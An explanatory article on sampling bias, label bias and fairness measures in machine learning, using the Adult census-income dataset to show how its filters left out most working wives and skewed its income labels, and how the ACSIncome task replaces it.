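# Sampling bias in training data and unfair predictions, with the census-income example

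## Samples, populations and measures of fair prediction

A standard exercise in machine learning uses census answers, such as age, schooling, occupation and weekly working hours, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Many published attempts use the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The incomes in the dataset are already known, so the exercise should produce a rule that works for other people, whose incomes have not been recorded.

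A model's target population is the people it will make predictions about, and its training sample is the set of records it learns from. Sampling bias exists when some members of the target population are more likely than others to enter the sample and nobody corrects for the difference. A model trained on such a sample can make more mistakes than necessary, and the mistakes can fall mostly on one group, meaning people who share a protected attribute such as sex or race.

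### How a sample shapes a model

A classifier is a rule f that takes a person's inputs x and returns a prediction f(x). To fit one, a programmer picks a family of candidate rules and a loss J, which is a number for how bad a mistake is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. An algorithm then searches the family for the rule with the lowest average loss over the n training records:

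average loss = (1/n) × [J(f(x₁), y₁) + … + J(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here y₁ is the recorded outcome of the first person, and so on. Every record counts the same, and people outside the sample don't appear in the formula at all. Sort the records by sex and the average turns into a weighted sum:

average loss = (share of men) × (average loss on men) + (share of women) × (average loss on women)

Suppose that 90 percent of the records belong to men, and that some adjustment to the rule would cut the error rate on men by 1 percentage point while raising it on women by 5. The average changes by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4 points, so the algorithm makes the adjustment. With equal numbers of men and women the same adjustment would raise the average by 2 points, and the algorithm would reject it. (Such trade-offs arise only when no single rule in the family is best for both groups.)

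ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures used to train image classifiers. About 45 percent of the pictures come from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. Suresh and Guttag (2019) recount in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at categories such as "bridegroom" on pictures from Pakistan or India than on those from North America and Western Europe.

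### A definition of sampling bias

Give every member of the target population a marker S, equal to 1 if their record ends up in the training sample and 0 if it doesn't. Write a for the person's group. Everything then turns on P(S = 1 | x, y, a), the probability that a person with inputs x, outcome y and group a gets in. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, treat the sample's distribution as the true distribution restricted to S = 1. Bayes' rule connects the two, and with the group written in, the connection is:

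P_sample(x, y, a) = P_target(x, y, a) × P(S = 1 | x, y, a) / P(S = 1)

The denominator is the average chance of inclusion. If everyone has the same chance, the fraction is 1 and the sample mirrors the population, apart from random variation. If people of some kind have twice the average chance, they are twice as common in the sample as they should be. Weighting can't correct for people who have no chance of inclusion, because the sample contains no records of them. Cortes and colleagues assume there are no such people.

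The definition makes bias a relation between a sample and a population, so the same dataset can be representative for one purpose and biased for another. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) gives the example of a database of everyone convicted of a crime. It is a complete record of convicted people but a badly skewed sample of people who commit crimes, because police and judges choose whom to stop, suspect and believe. Data can also become unrepresentative as a population changes. Suresh and Guttag remark that data from the Boston of thirty years ago probably won't reflect Boston today.

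In the mildest case, a person's chance of being included in the sample depends only on their group. A survey might give every woman the same chance of being included, but half the chance it gives every man. Women are then underrepresented, meaning their share of the sample is smaller than their share of the target population. The women in the sample still resemble women in that population, with a similar mix of jobs and incomes.

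Inclusion in the sample can also depend on the inputs. This is commonly called covariate shift, the term used in *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020). *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) uses a version in which inclusion depends on both inputs and group. For example, few people over 70 will answer a survey that runs through a smartphone app. The sample will contain very few 75-year-old accountants, but the share of high earners among them will be right as long as income plays no further part in who answers.

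Outcome-dependent selection is worse. If high earners refuse to answer more often than low earners with the same age, job and schooling, the sample understates the share of high earners among people with those inputs, and the model learns the wrong share. Something similar happens in the Current Population Survey, the source of the Adult records. *Trouble in the Tails?* (Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2019) compared survey records with administrative earnings data and found that people at the bottom and top of the earnings range were the most likely to leave the earnings question blank. It also found that nonresponse did no harm over most of the range. For a model with a cutoff at $50,000, the damage is probably moderate because the missing people come from both sides of the cutoff.

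Real data collection mixes these cases, and it can be hard to tell which one applies. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bank that learns whether a loan gets repaid only if it grants the loan. The bank's records look the same whether loan officers decided purely from the application form or also used an impression that nobody wrote down. Selection depended on the inputs in the first case, but if the impression was related to repayment, selection in the second case depended on the outcome, even among applicants with identical forms.

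### Small minorities, wrong labels and real gaps

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often. She collects many more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He collects more records of women too, but this doesn't help, because his labels are human ratings and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones. Only the smile detector had a sampling problem, though people tend to call both problems "biased data".

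Even an unbiased sample can contain too few examples of a group. If a group makes up 1 percent of adults, a perfectly representative sample of 10,000 includes 100 of its members. If 15 percent of them earn more than $50,000, the model has only 15 high earners from that group to learn from. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a group that is 5 percent of the population, for which sampling from the true distribution will still tend to produce a less robust model. They call this "representation bias" although there is no selection bias. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the term the same way, with pregnant people in a medical dataset as its example. The usage is reasonable, but it covers two problems with different remedies. A biased sample needs to be corrected to match the population, while a small minority in a representative sample needs to be sampled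 beyond its share of the population.

Label bias means that recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. The Current Population Survey has some label bias too. According to the Census Bureau's *Spouses Report Earnings Differently When Wives Earn More* (2018), couples in which the wife earns more overstate the husband's pay by 2.9 percent on average and understate hers by 1.5 percent, compared with tax filings. At those rates, a wife who earns $50,500 is recorded at about $49,740 and labeled a low earner, while a husband who earns $49,000 is recorded at about $50,420 and labeled a high earner. In *Manning Up and Womaning Down*, Heggeness and Murray-Close found that, among couples with nearly equal pay, those in which the wife earned just more than her husband were 15.9 percentage points more likely to under-report her relative earnings than those in which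 she earned just less. The effect on this particular label must be small because only people near $50,000 change category, but it pushes women and men in opposite directions.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) defines label bias and selection bias so that they differ in only one respect. Both affect a record with a probability that depends on the person's group and true outcome, but label bias flips the record's label, while selection bias removes the record. Suppose 20 of 100 women earn more than $50,000. If label bias flips the labels of five high earners, the file shows 15 high earners among 100 women, or 15 percent. If selection bias removes those five women instead, the file shows 15 among 95, or 15.8 percent. The two files are hard to tell apart, but they call for different remedies. A surveyor could find the five missing women, but if a faulty form caused the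 wrong labels, interviewing more women with that form would only produce more of them.

Sometimes a closer look at the data can rule out a suspected explanation for a gap between groups. Favier and colleagues give a toy dataset of 63 men and 37 women, in which 45 men and 10 women have the favourable outcome. We can test whether wrong labels could have produced this gap if men and women really did equally well. The test treats the counts as exact proportions and assumes that labels are right more often than wrong and that errors do not depend on schooling.

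Every man with a doctorate has the favourable label and every man with only a bachelor's degree lacks it, so no man's label was flipped, and the true rate for men is 45/63, about 71 percent. Six of the nine women with doctorates have the favourable label, so a woman's true favourable label is kept at least two-thirds of the time, and the true rate for women is at most (10/37) ÷ (2/3), about 41 percent. Wrong labels therefore can't account for the whole gap if the assumption about schooling holds, but real errors may well violate it.

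Finally, the gap may be real. Suppose that a firm pays a man $52,000 and a woman $47,000 for the same work, and that both report their pay correctly to a surveyor who picked them at random. The sample and the labels are both sound, and a model that predicts a lower income for her is accurate. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and treat it as an objection to the state of the world, which perfect sampling would not resolve. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Results showing 5 percent women would be accurate, but people can still reasonably object to them.

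A recorded gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a lending example in which men and women have different recorded repayment rates, either because the true rates differ or because the records are skewed. In the skewed case, the model matches the recorded repayments well, but its predictions move further from the true ones as the skew grows, and this error can't be detected from the training data. The distinction matters in practice because, in the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias harmed fairness considerably more than underrepresentation did.

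### Measures of fairness

The usual measures can be computed from an invented example in which a model gives each of 2,000 people a score of 0.6 or 0.1. The score is the model's estimate of the chance that the person earns more than $50,000, and a score of 0.6 counts as a positive prediction.

| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6, earn more than $50,000 | 240 | 60 |
| Score 0.6, earn less | 160 | 40 |
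| Score 0.1, earn more than $50,000 | 60 | 90 |
| Score 0.1, earn less | 540 | 810 |
| Base rate | 30% | 15% |
| Positive predictions | 40% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 4.7% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 60% | 60% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. The true positive rate is the share of high earners who get a positive prediction, or 240 of 300 men and 60 of 150 women. The false positive rate is the share of low earners who get a positive prediction, or 160 of 700 men and 40 of 850 women.

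Demographic parity holds when the model makes positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Here the rates are 40 and 10 percent, so the model does not satisfy it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) argues that demographic parity is a poor standard. Even a perfect model would fail it here, since 30 percent of these men and 15 percent of these women earn above the income threshold. A model could also pass with accurate predictions for men and poor ones for women, as long as the positive rates matched. The paper notes that this can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few or no members of one group, so it is a real risk with unrepresentative samples.

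Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rate is the same in every group, and equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate. A perfect model meets both criteria, but the model in the table meets neither because it correctly identifies 80 percent of the high-earning men and only 40 percent of the high-earning women.

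The same model fully meets another standard, calibration within groups, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines a score as calibrated within groups when, in each group, a fraction v of the people with score v have the outcome. Among people with a score of 0.6, 60 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women earn more than $50,000. Among those with a score of 0.1, 10 percent of each group do.

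This pattern set off a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when base rates differ this much, equally reliable ratings must have different error rates for the two groups.

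### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Chouldechova's argument rests on one identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If a fraction p of a group are high earners, true positives make up p × TPR of the group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so false positives make up p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. Dividing by 1 − p gives the false positive rate, the share of low earners wrongly predicted to be high earners. If PPV and TPR are the same for men and women, only p/(1 − p) can differ. It is 0.43 for the men in the table and 0.18 for the women, so their false positive rates must differ unless the model's positive predictions are never wrong.

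One can choose which measure differs between women and men. Suppose that a better model found 80 percent of high-earning women, as it does for men, and that 60 percent of its positive predictions for women were correct. It would produce 120 true positives and 80 false positives for women, whose false positive rate would be 9.4 percent, compared with 22.9 percent for men. The model would satisfy equal opportunity but have unequal false positive rates, a trade-off that *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also describes. If women instead had exactly the same error rates as men, there would be 120 true positives and about 194 false positives for women, and 38 percent of their positive predictions would be correct, compared with 60 percent for men.

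Kleinberg and colleagues prove the result for scores in general. In a calibrated model the scores of a group add up to its number of high earners: 300 for the men, 150 for the women. Let H be the average score of a group's high earners and L the average score of its low earners. Averaged over the whole group, calibration gives

(1 − p) × L + p × H = p, which rearranges to L / (1 − H) = p / (1 − p)

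If H and L are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where L = 0 and H = 1. In the table, H is 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women. The women's scores add up to less than the men's, and because the model doesn't identify exactly which women are high earners, high-earning women get lower scores than high-earning men. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

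Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. A group's rate of positive predictions is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their rates of positive predictions can match only if TPR equals FPR, which makes the predictions unrelated to income. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) calls that outcome random selection. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, since calibrated scores average to each group's base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), summarizing earlier work, lists every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration as incompatible when base rates differ.

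The size of this problem depends on how accurate the model is. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) take any score that is calibrated over the whole population and add up its miscalibration within groups and its gaps in average score between people with the same outcome, weighting each term by how common the situation is. The total always equals the model's mean squared error times the difference between one group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. For the table, that is 0.1275 × (0.667 − 0.452), or 0.0274. Calibration within groups is exact, so the whole amount comes from unequal scores, with 0.0100 among high earners and 0.0174 among low earners. Violations in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total doesn't show that a model is fair. Still, if better data make such a model more accurate,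 the total falls, which is a reason to care about samples whichever fairness measure one prefers.

All of these measures describe the target population, but people usually compute them on test records from the same source as the training sample. Suppose the survey misses half of the high-earning women, whatever their jobs. The women's column then holds 30 high earners with a score of 0.6 and 45 with a score of 0.1, next to the same 850 low earners. The true positive rate is still 40 percent, and the false positive rate is also unchanged. But the base rate drops from 15 percent to 8.1 percent, and only 30 of the 70 positive predictions for women, or 43 percent, look correct. An auditor with only this sample would wrongly conclude that the model overrates women.

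## Who is in the census-income data and who is missing

About two-thirds of the people in the Adult dataset are men, a much larger share than among American workers. This matters because researchers have relied on the dataset for years. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used it, the earliest from 2009. Two popular fairness toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, include it as a standard example. When one of those papers reports a gap between women and men, part of the gap may come from how the dataset was compiled in the 1990s.

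### From the survey to the file

The Adult records come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the US government uses to measure unemployment. Every March the Census Bureau adds questions about income and work in the previous calendar year. The records are from the March 1994 round, so the incomes are from 1993.

The survey covers civilians in ordinary housing and members of the armed forces who live among them, according to a description from the DDI Alliance, which sets standards for documenting surveys. Prisoners, nursing-home residents and soldiers in barracks therefore had no chance of being included. Taking part is voluntary, so the file also lacks people who declined to be interviewed.

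Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics extracted the records, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. The repository's *Adult* (1996) lists Becker's four conditions: age above 16, adjusted gross income above $100, a survey weight above 1, and weekly working hours above 0. A larger dataset from the same survey holds 299,285 records for 1994 and 1995, or roughly 150,000 a year, so Becker's conditions kept about a third of the people surveyed.

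The age condition removes everyone aged 16 or under, although official employment statistics count 16-year-olds. The condition on hours removes people who did no work, including most retired people, stay-at-home parents, many students, and people who were unemployed all year. It probably removes more adults than any other condition would by itself. A model trained on the file has no examples of these people, so it is unlikely to predict their incomes well.

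The weight condition removes very few records. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey without this condition and got 49,531 records, 689 more than the published 48,842. They think omitting the condition explains most of the difference.

The income condition removes people with little or no taxable income, such as those who lived on untaxed benefits and business owners who made a loss. It also seems to have had a much larger effect on married couples.

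Rebuilding the Adult dataset was slow because the published notes didn't name the survey's variables, and the survey had more than 400 candidates. For each column of the dataset, Ding and colleagues picked a likely variable and translated its codes. They accepted it only if every Adult record had an exact match in the survey on that variable and all the ones already accepted. Thirteen of the 15 columns passed, country of birth nearly did, and the survey weight did not. Because the conditions listed in Becker's notes reproduce the file so closely, he probably didn't apply any others.

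Many users narrow the data further by deleting records with missing values, which removes 3,620 people and leaves 45,222. According to the notes that came with the data, the *uci census codebook*, this raises the share with incomes above $50,000 from 23.93 to 24.78 percent, so only about 13 percent of the deleted people had high incomes. Women are 41 percent of the deleted records but 33 percent of the whole file. Deleting these records therefore makes the file slightly richer and more male. The missing values are mostly in the columns for occupation and type of employer, and many of the deleted people had probably worked in 1993 but had no job by March 1994.

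### The missing wives

The full file contains 32,650 men (66.8 percent) and 16,192 women. In it, 30.4 percent of the men and 10.9 percent of the women have the high-income label. Among complete records, 67.5 percent of the people are men, and 31.2 percent of the men and 11.4 percent of the women have the high-income label.

Women made up about 46 percent of Americans with jobs in 1994, according to official employment figures, but they make up 33 percent of the file. They are therefore underrepresented if the target population is the American workforce.

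Married women account for nearly all of the shortfall. The file contains 19,716 husbands and only 2,331 wives, or about 12 wives for every 100 husbands. The survey codes both partners in a household's main couple, one as husband and the other as wife, so it must have started with about as many of each. Fewer wives than husbands had jobs, but the difference was too small to explain the gap in the file. About three in five married women were in the labour force in 1994, compared with about three in four married men, which would leave around 80 wives for every 100 husbands.

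The income condition is the likely cause. Adjusted gross income is a tax-return figure equal to taxable income from all sources minus certain items, such as some pension contributions. Married couples in the United States usually file one return together. According to IPUMS CPS, a project that distributes the survey's data to researchers, the Census Bureau calculated this figure with a model that simulated people's tax returns, rather than asking respondents for it.

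*New Methods for Simulating CPS Taxes* (O'Hara, 2004) describes the model in use at the time. The model grouped people into tax-filing units, gave married people joint returns, and added up the income they reported in the survey. According to the IPUMS CPS entry for *UH_AGI_A1*, the variable that covers 1994, the "value is from tax filing unit head".

That note can be read in two ways. The Census Bureau may have copied a couple's total onto both partners' records, or it may have entered the total only for the head of the unit and recorded zero for the other partner. If it copied the total, the income condition would have treated husbands and wives alike, and the file would contain thousands more wives. If it recorded zero for the other partner, the condition would have removed one spouse, usually the wife, from nearly every couple that filed jointly. Only the second reading fits the lopsided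 count. The published documentation doesn't mention this effect, so this is an inference, but it's hard to see what else could have caused the imbalance. The age condition treats spouses alike, the 80-to-100 estimate already accounts for the condition on hours, and the weight condition removed only a few hundred people.

Two rough checks are possible. If about 13,000 wives are missing, adding them would raise women's share of the file to 47 percent, close to the official figure for workers. If each record is really a tax return, the share of married people in the file should resemble the share of joint returns in the tax model. Sisson and Short (2001), in *Measuring and Modeling Taxes in the Survey of Income and Program Participation*, report that 46 percent of the model's returns with taxable income were joint, and 46 percent of the records in the Adult file belong to people living with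 a husband or wife. The match may be partly luck, since the tax figure is for 1997 and includes people who didn't work.

### What the income label measures

The label has the same problem as the filter. According to the codebook, Becker and Kohavi made the label by splitting adjusted gross income at $50,000. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) indirectly confirms this when it notes that the label in that sister dataset comes from a person's total income instead of adjusted gross income and may therefore behave differently.

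For a married person, then, the label probably records whether the couple had more than $50,000 between them. The training portion of the file, which has 32,561 records, supports this:

| | Records | Share with the high-income label |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands | 13,193 | 45% |
| Wives | 1,568 | 48% |
| Other men | about 8,600 | 9% |
| Other women | about 9,200 | 5% |

In this data, wives have a slightly higher rate of high income than husbands and ten times the rate of other women. That would be very surprising if the label measured a wife's own income, but wives and husbands should have similar rates if it measures the income of couples.

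This changes how to interpret the best-known fact about the dataset, that men are nearly three times as likely as women to have a high income. Husbands are 61 percent of the men in the training portion, while wives are only 15 percent of the women. If wives were also 61 percent of the women, and the rates in the table stayed the same, women's base rate would be 0.61 × 48 + 0.39 × 5, or about 31 percent, the same as men's. So the gap in the file comes almost entirely from which spouse the filter kept. The wives who remain may be unusual, so the exact match could be partly a coincidence. Women did earn less than men in 1993, but the Adult label is a poor measure of how much less.

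The misreporting described earlier is less of a problem for joint income. When a wife earns more than her husband, the couple's errors in reporting his pay and hers partly cancel in the total.

The kind of selection depends on which inputs a model uses. Marital status is one of the Adult inputs. If the filter removed wives regardless of their income, the share of married women with the high-income label is still about right. A model that uses marital status can learn that share, so for this model the selection is on inputs and group. Some people drop marital status, perhaps because it reveals sex so clearly in this file. The remaining inputs can't separate wives from other women as well, and the filter has removed the women who were most likely to have the label. For a model without marital status, the selection therefore depends partly on the outcome, and the model will learn too low a rate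 for women in general.

How biased the sample is also depends on the target population. The file may be a fairly good sample of working people who head a tax-filing unit, but hardly anyone uses it that way. For the usual task of predicting one person's income, it omits most working wives and gives many of the remaining married people a label that describes two people's income.

The survey didn't ask about capital gains, the profits people make by selling things like shares or property. O'Hara explains in *Tax Variable Imputation in the Current Population Survey* that from 1979 to 2002 the tax model picked people at random to receive a gain. It gave them the average amount for their income bracket, taken from tax statistics, and counted it as part of their adjusted gross income. As a result, a few people near the cutoff got a high-income label through random selection.

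Capital gains are also an input in the Adult dataset, and IPUMS CPS lists them among the simulated variables. A model can learn to recognise the simulated averages. For example, hundreds of records show a gain of exactly $15,024, and all of them have the high-income label. A model trained on this column partly learns patterns created by the Census Bureau's simulation, which would not help it make predictions about real people.

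### The survey weights

The "fnlwgt" column in the Adult dataset is the survey's final weight, which is the number of people in the population that a record stands for. The file leaves out the decimal point before the last two digits, so the average entry of about 189,700 corresponds to about 1,900 people. The weights range from about 120 people to about 14,900.

Weights differ mainly because the survey doesn't give everyone the same chance of selection. It consists of 51 separate samples, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C., each with its own probability of selection. Small states get more than their share of interviews so that their estimates aren't too noisy. Suppose the survey interviews 1,000 of the million adults in a small state and 5,000 of the 20 million in a large one. The small state has 17 percent of the records but less than 5 percent of the adults. A weight of 1,000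 for each record from the small state and 4,000 for each record from the large one restores the right proportions.

The Census Bureau also adjusts the weights to match independent population estimates. The codebook describes three sets of targets: the population aged 16 and over in each state, Hispanic origin by age and sex, and race by age and sex. Adjusting the weights to match one set usually makes them stop matching the others, so the Bureau goes through all three in turn and repeats the cycle six times, a method statisticians call raking. If young Black men answer the survey less often than other people, for example, those who do answer get larger weights.

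Raking corrects for differences in age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and state, but not for differences in income within those categories. If rich white men in their fifties refuse interviews more often than other white men of that age, raking gives the absent men's weight to less wealthy ones.

Applying the survey weights improves the balance between states but still leaves far too few married women. The Census Bureau calculated the weights for the whole survey before the Adult file existed, and when Becker's filter deleted a record, its weight was lost too. The remaining weights add up to about 93 million people, at a time when about 123 million Americans had jobs.

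According to the UCI entry for the sister dataset, anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the population must use the survey weight, because the sample is stratified, meaning that the survey sampled different parts of the population at different rates. The weight should not, however, be an input to a classifier. An unweighted average over the records describes only the people in the sample, so the weight is needed to describe the population. But a new person whose income one wants to predict has no survey weight, since it depends on how the survey was run in that person's state.

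The Adult entry has no such warning and lists the weight as one of the 14 features, so anyone who uses all the columns includes it. This is a mistake, though probably not a very damaging one. Because the Bureau sets weights partly by race, age and sex, the column could also be a weak proxy, an input that reveals something about a person's group even without the race and sex columns.

### The $50,000 cutoff

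Ding and colleagues criticize the dataset for a different reason, which is that its $50,000 cutoff is extreme. They put the median income in 1994 at $26,000, and the cutoff at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. They present these percentiles as figures for the United States, but the same percentages of each group's records in the Adult file have the low-income label, so they are best read as describing the filtered records. If many of the incomes in those records belong to couples, an individual income of $50,000 was even rarer.

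Because the original survey gives incomes in dollars, Ding and colleagues could vary the income cutoff. They tried values from $6,000 to about $70,000, and for each one they trained a model and measured its accuracy and the gaps between groups. They then applied three common methods for achieving demographic parity. One changes the data before training, another builds the requirement into training, and the third adjusts the decision threshold for each group after training.

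The results depended heavily on the income threshold. The methods reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The method that acts during training enforced demographic parity at every threshold, but its gap in true positive rates kept growing as the threshold rose. A researcher who tested only the standard $50,000 cutoff could easily conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy.

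Demographic parity results at a high income cutoff are hard to trust because the rates of positive predictions for different groups can't be far apart when almost nobody gets one. At a cutoff of $10 million, a model would predict a low income for everybody and satisfy demographic parity perfectly, so we couldn't use that result to judge how it treats women.

High cutoffs also leave few people for estimating a true positive rate. Ding and colleagues tested on 13,755 records in these experiments. About a tenth of the people in the Adult file are Black, and 12 percent of them have high incomes, so a test set of that size would include roughly 160 Black high earners. An estimate from 160 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell whether one method is better than another.

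### High accuracy and missed high earners

Models trained on the Adult dataset appear to be more accurate for Black people and women than for people overall. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. It was right for 85 percent of people overall, 91.4 percent of Black people and 92.7 percent of women. The researchers call this untypical, since models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

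The logistic regression is more accurate for women mostly because more of the women in the data have low incomes. A rule that predicts a low income for everyone is right for 89 percent of women but only 70 percent of men. The regression must have been right for about 81 percent of men to reach 85 percent overall. It therefore beats the trivial rule by about 11 or 12 percentage points for men and by less than 4 for women, so by this measure it has learned much more about men.

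Accuracy combines two very different rates:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Only 10.9 percent of the women in the data have high incomes, so the true positive rate has little influence on the model's accuracy for women. Among 1,000 women, 109 would have high incomes, and an accuracy of 92.7 percent would mean 73 mistakes. If all 73 are high earners whom the model missed, it found only 36 of the 109, a true positive rate of 33 percent. If all 73 are low earners whom it wrongly predicted to be high earners, it found every high earner, so the true positive rate is 100 percent at the same accuracy.

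A model that found half of the high-earning women would reach about the same accuracy with a false positive rate of 2 percent. It would look excellent in a table of accuracy by group despite missing the other half. If someone used it to decide whom to offer a mortgage, the women it missed would have good reason to complain.

The same thing happens with race. Ding and colleagues also trained a stronger kind of model, gradient-boosted decision trees, on their reconstruction of the data. It was right for 86.4 percent of people overall, but it correctly identified only 58.0 percent of white high earners and 46.5 percent of Black ones. Black people had the higher accuracy in the logistic regression but the lower true positive rate here. The models are different, so this isn't a strict comparison, but the two results are compatible because most Black people in the data have the low-income label,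 which is easy to predict, and the accuracy figure mostly reflects them.

### ACSIncome, the intended replacement

Ding and colleagues wanted researchers to stop depending on the Adult dataset, so they built several new prediction tasks and a software package, Folktables, that downloads the data. ACSIncome, the new task closest to the old one, uses the American Community Survey, a much larger Census Bureau survey that goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The law requires people to answer it, which should reduce refusals.

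The conditions for inclusion look almost the same as Becker's: age above 16, income of at least $100, at least one hour of work in a usual week, and a survey weight of at least 1. But both the filter and the label now use the person's own total income. A wife who earns $30,000 stays in the data with the low-income label, whatever her husband earns. This removes the most likely cause of the missing wives, although Ding and colleagues don't discuss their absence and seem to have chosen the variable for other reasons.

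ACSIncome has ten inputs: age, type of employer, schooling, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the head of the household, weekly hours, sex and race. Unlike the Adult dataset, it leaves out simulated capital gains and the survey weight. It has 1,664,500 records for 2018, about 34 times as many as Adult. Researchers can choose any state and any year from 2014 to 2018.

The new task keeps the $50,000 cutoff so that it can stand in for the old one, but after 25 years of inflation that cutoff is far less extreme. Predicting a low income for everyone is now right only 63.1 percent of the time. Gradient-boosted trees reach 79.7 percent, which is lower than the usual Adult scores but a much bigger improvement over that baseline. Folktables lets users change the cutoff, and anyone who reports a fairness result should probably try several.

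Like the old task, the new one in Folktables by default uses the survey weight only to decide whether to include a record, and then counts every included record once. Ding and colleagues state in the documentation that users must take the weights into account if they want the sample to represent the US population. In the experiments behind the accuracy figures above, they also took at most 100,000 records from any state, which further reduced the largest states' share of the data. Training on this data minimizes average loss over the survey records rather than over the country's workers.

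## Too few examples from one group

When a person's chance of entering the training sample depends only on their group, the people sampled from each group still resemble that group as a whole. The formula that connects the sample to the population shows why. If s(a) is the chance of inclusion in group a, it becomes

P_sample(x, y, a) = P_target(x, y, a) × s(a) / P(S = 1)

Adding this up over all inputs and outcomes gives the group's share of the sample, which contains the same factor s(a)/P(S = 1). Dividing by that share cancels the factor:

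P_sample(x, y | a) = P_target(x, y | a)

Among women with any given inputs, the share of high earners is therefore right too, apart from random variation.

Having too few examples from one group changes the relation between inputs and outcome only when the groups are pooled. Suppose 60 percent of 45-year-old male managers and 40 percent of 45-year-old female managers earn more than $50,000. If half of these managers are women, the pooled rate is 50 percent, but in a sample where only a fifth are women, it is 56 percent. A model that is given each person's sex can still learn the 40 percent rate for women, but a model without that information will learn 56 percent for everyone.

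This kind of underrepresentation can do harm in only two ways. With fewer records of women, the model's estimates for women are noisier, and a rule shared by both sexes can fit men better than women.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates the gap in errors between two groups into three parts. The main prediction for a person is the majority vote of models trained with the same algorithm on many random training sets of the same size, or the average of their predictions if the prediction is a number. The optimal prediction is the one made by a Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the fewest expected errors possible with the available inputs.

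Noise is the error of the optimal prediction, which exists because people with identical inputs can have different incomes. Bias is the difference between the main prediction and the optimal one. (This is a statistical term and has nothing to do with prejudice or with who is in the sample.) Variance measures how much the individual models disagree with the main prediction. With squared error, a group's expected error is the sum of its average noise N, bias B and variance V, so the gap between women and men is

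gap = |(N_women − N_men) + (B_women − B_men) + (V_women − V_men)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the same formula holds once some terms get different weights. Suppose 60 percent of women with certain inputs are high earners. The optimal prediction is "high", which is wrong 40 percent of the time. If 7 in 10 training sets lead to that prediction, the expected error is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 46 percent, so variance raises the error by 6 percentage points. If only 3 in 10 do, the main prediction is "low" and the expected error is 54 percent. Variance then lowers the error, because always predicting "low" would be wrong 60 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract variance wherever the main prediction differs from the optimal one.

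More records reduce the variance in a model's error, a more flexible model can reduce the bias, and only more informative inputs reduce the noise. If noise differs between groups, making expected errors equal requires either new information or predictions that are worse than optimal for someone. If a shared rule suits men but fits women badly, the poor fit counts as bias, because the optimal prediction in this scheme can depend on a person's sex. More records of the same kind won't fix that.

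### What more data does for the census-income gap

Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the Adult data without the sex column. It missed 44.8 percent of high-earning women and 38.8 percent of high-earning men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3 percent of low-earning women and 11.1 percent of low-earning men. The 6-point gap in miss rates could be due to chance, because the margins of error were 6.4 percentage points for women and 2.6 for men.

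Increasing the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000 cut the gap in miss rates by 40 percent. A random sample of 1,000 Adult records contains only about 36 women with the high-income label, so it isn't surprising that the model was bad at finding them.

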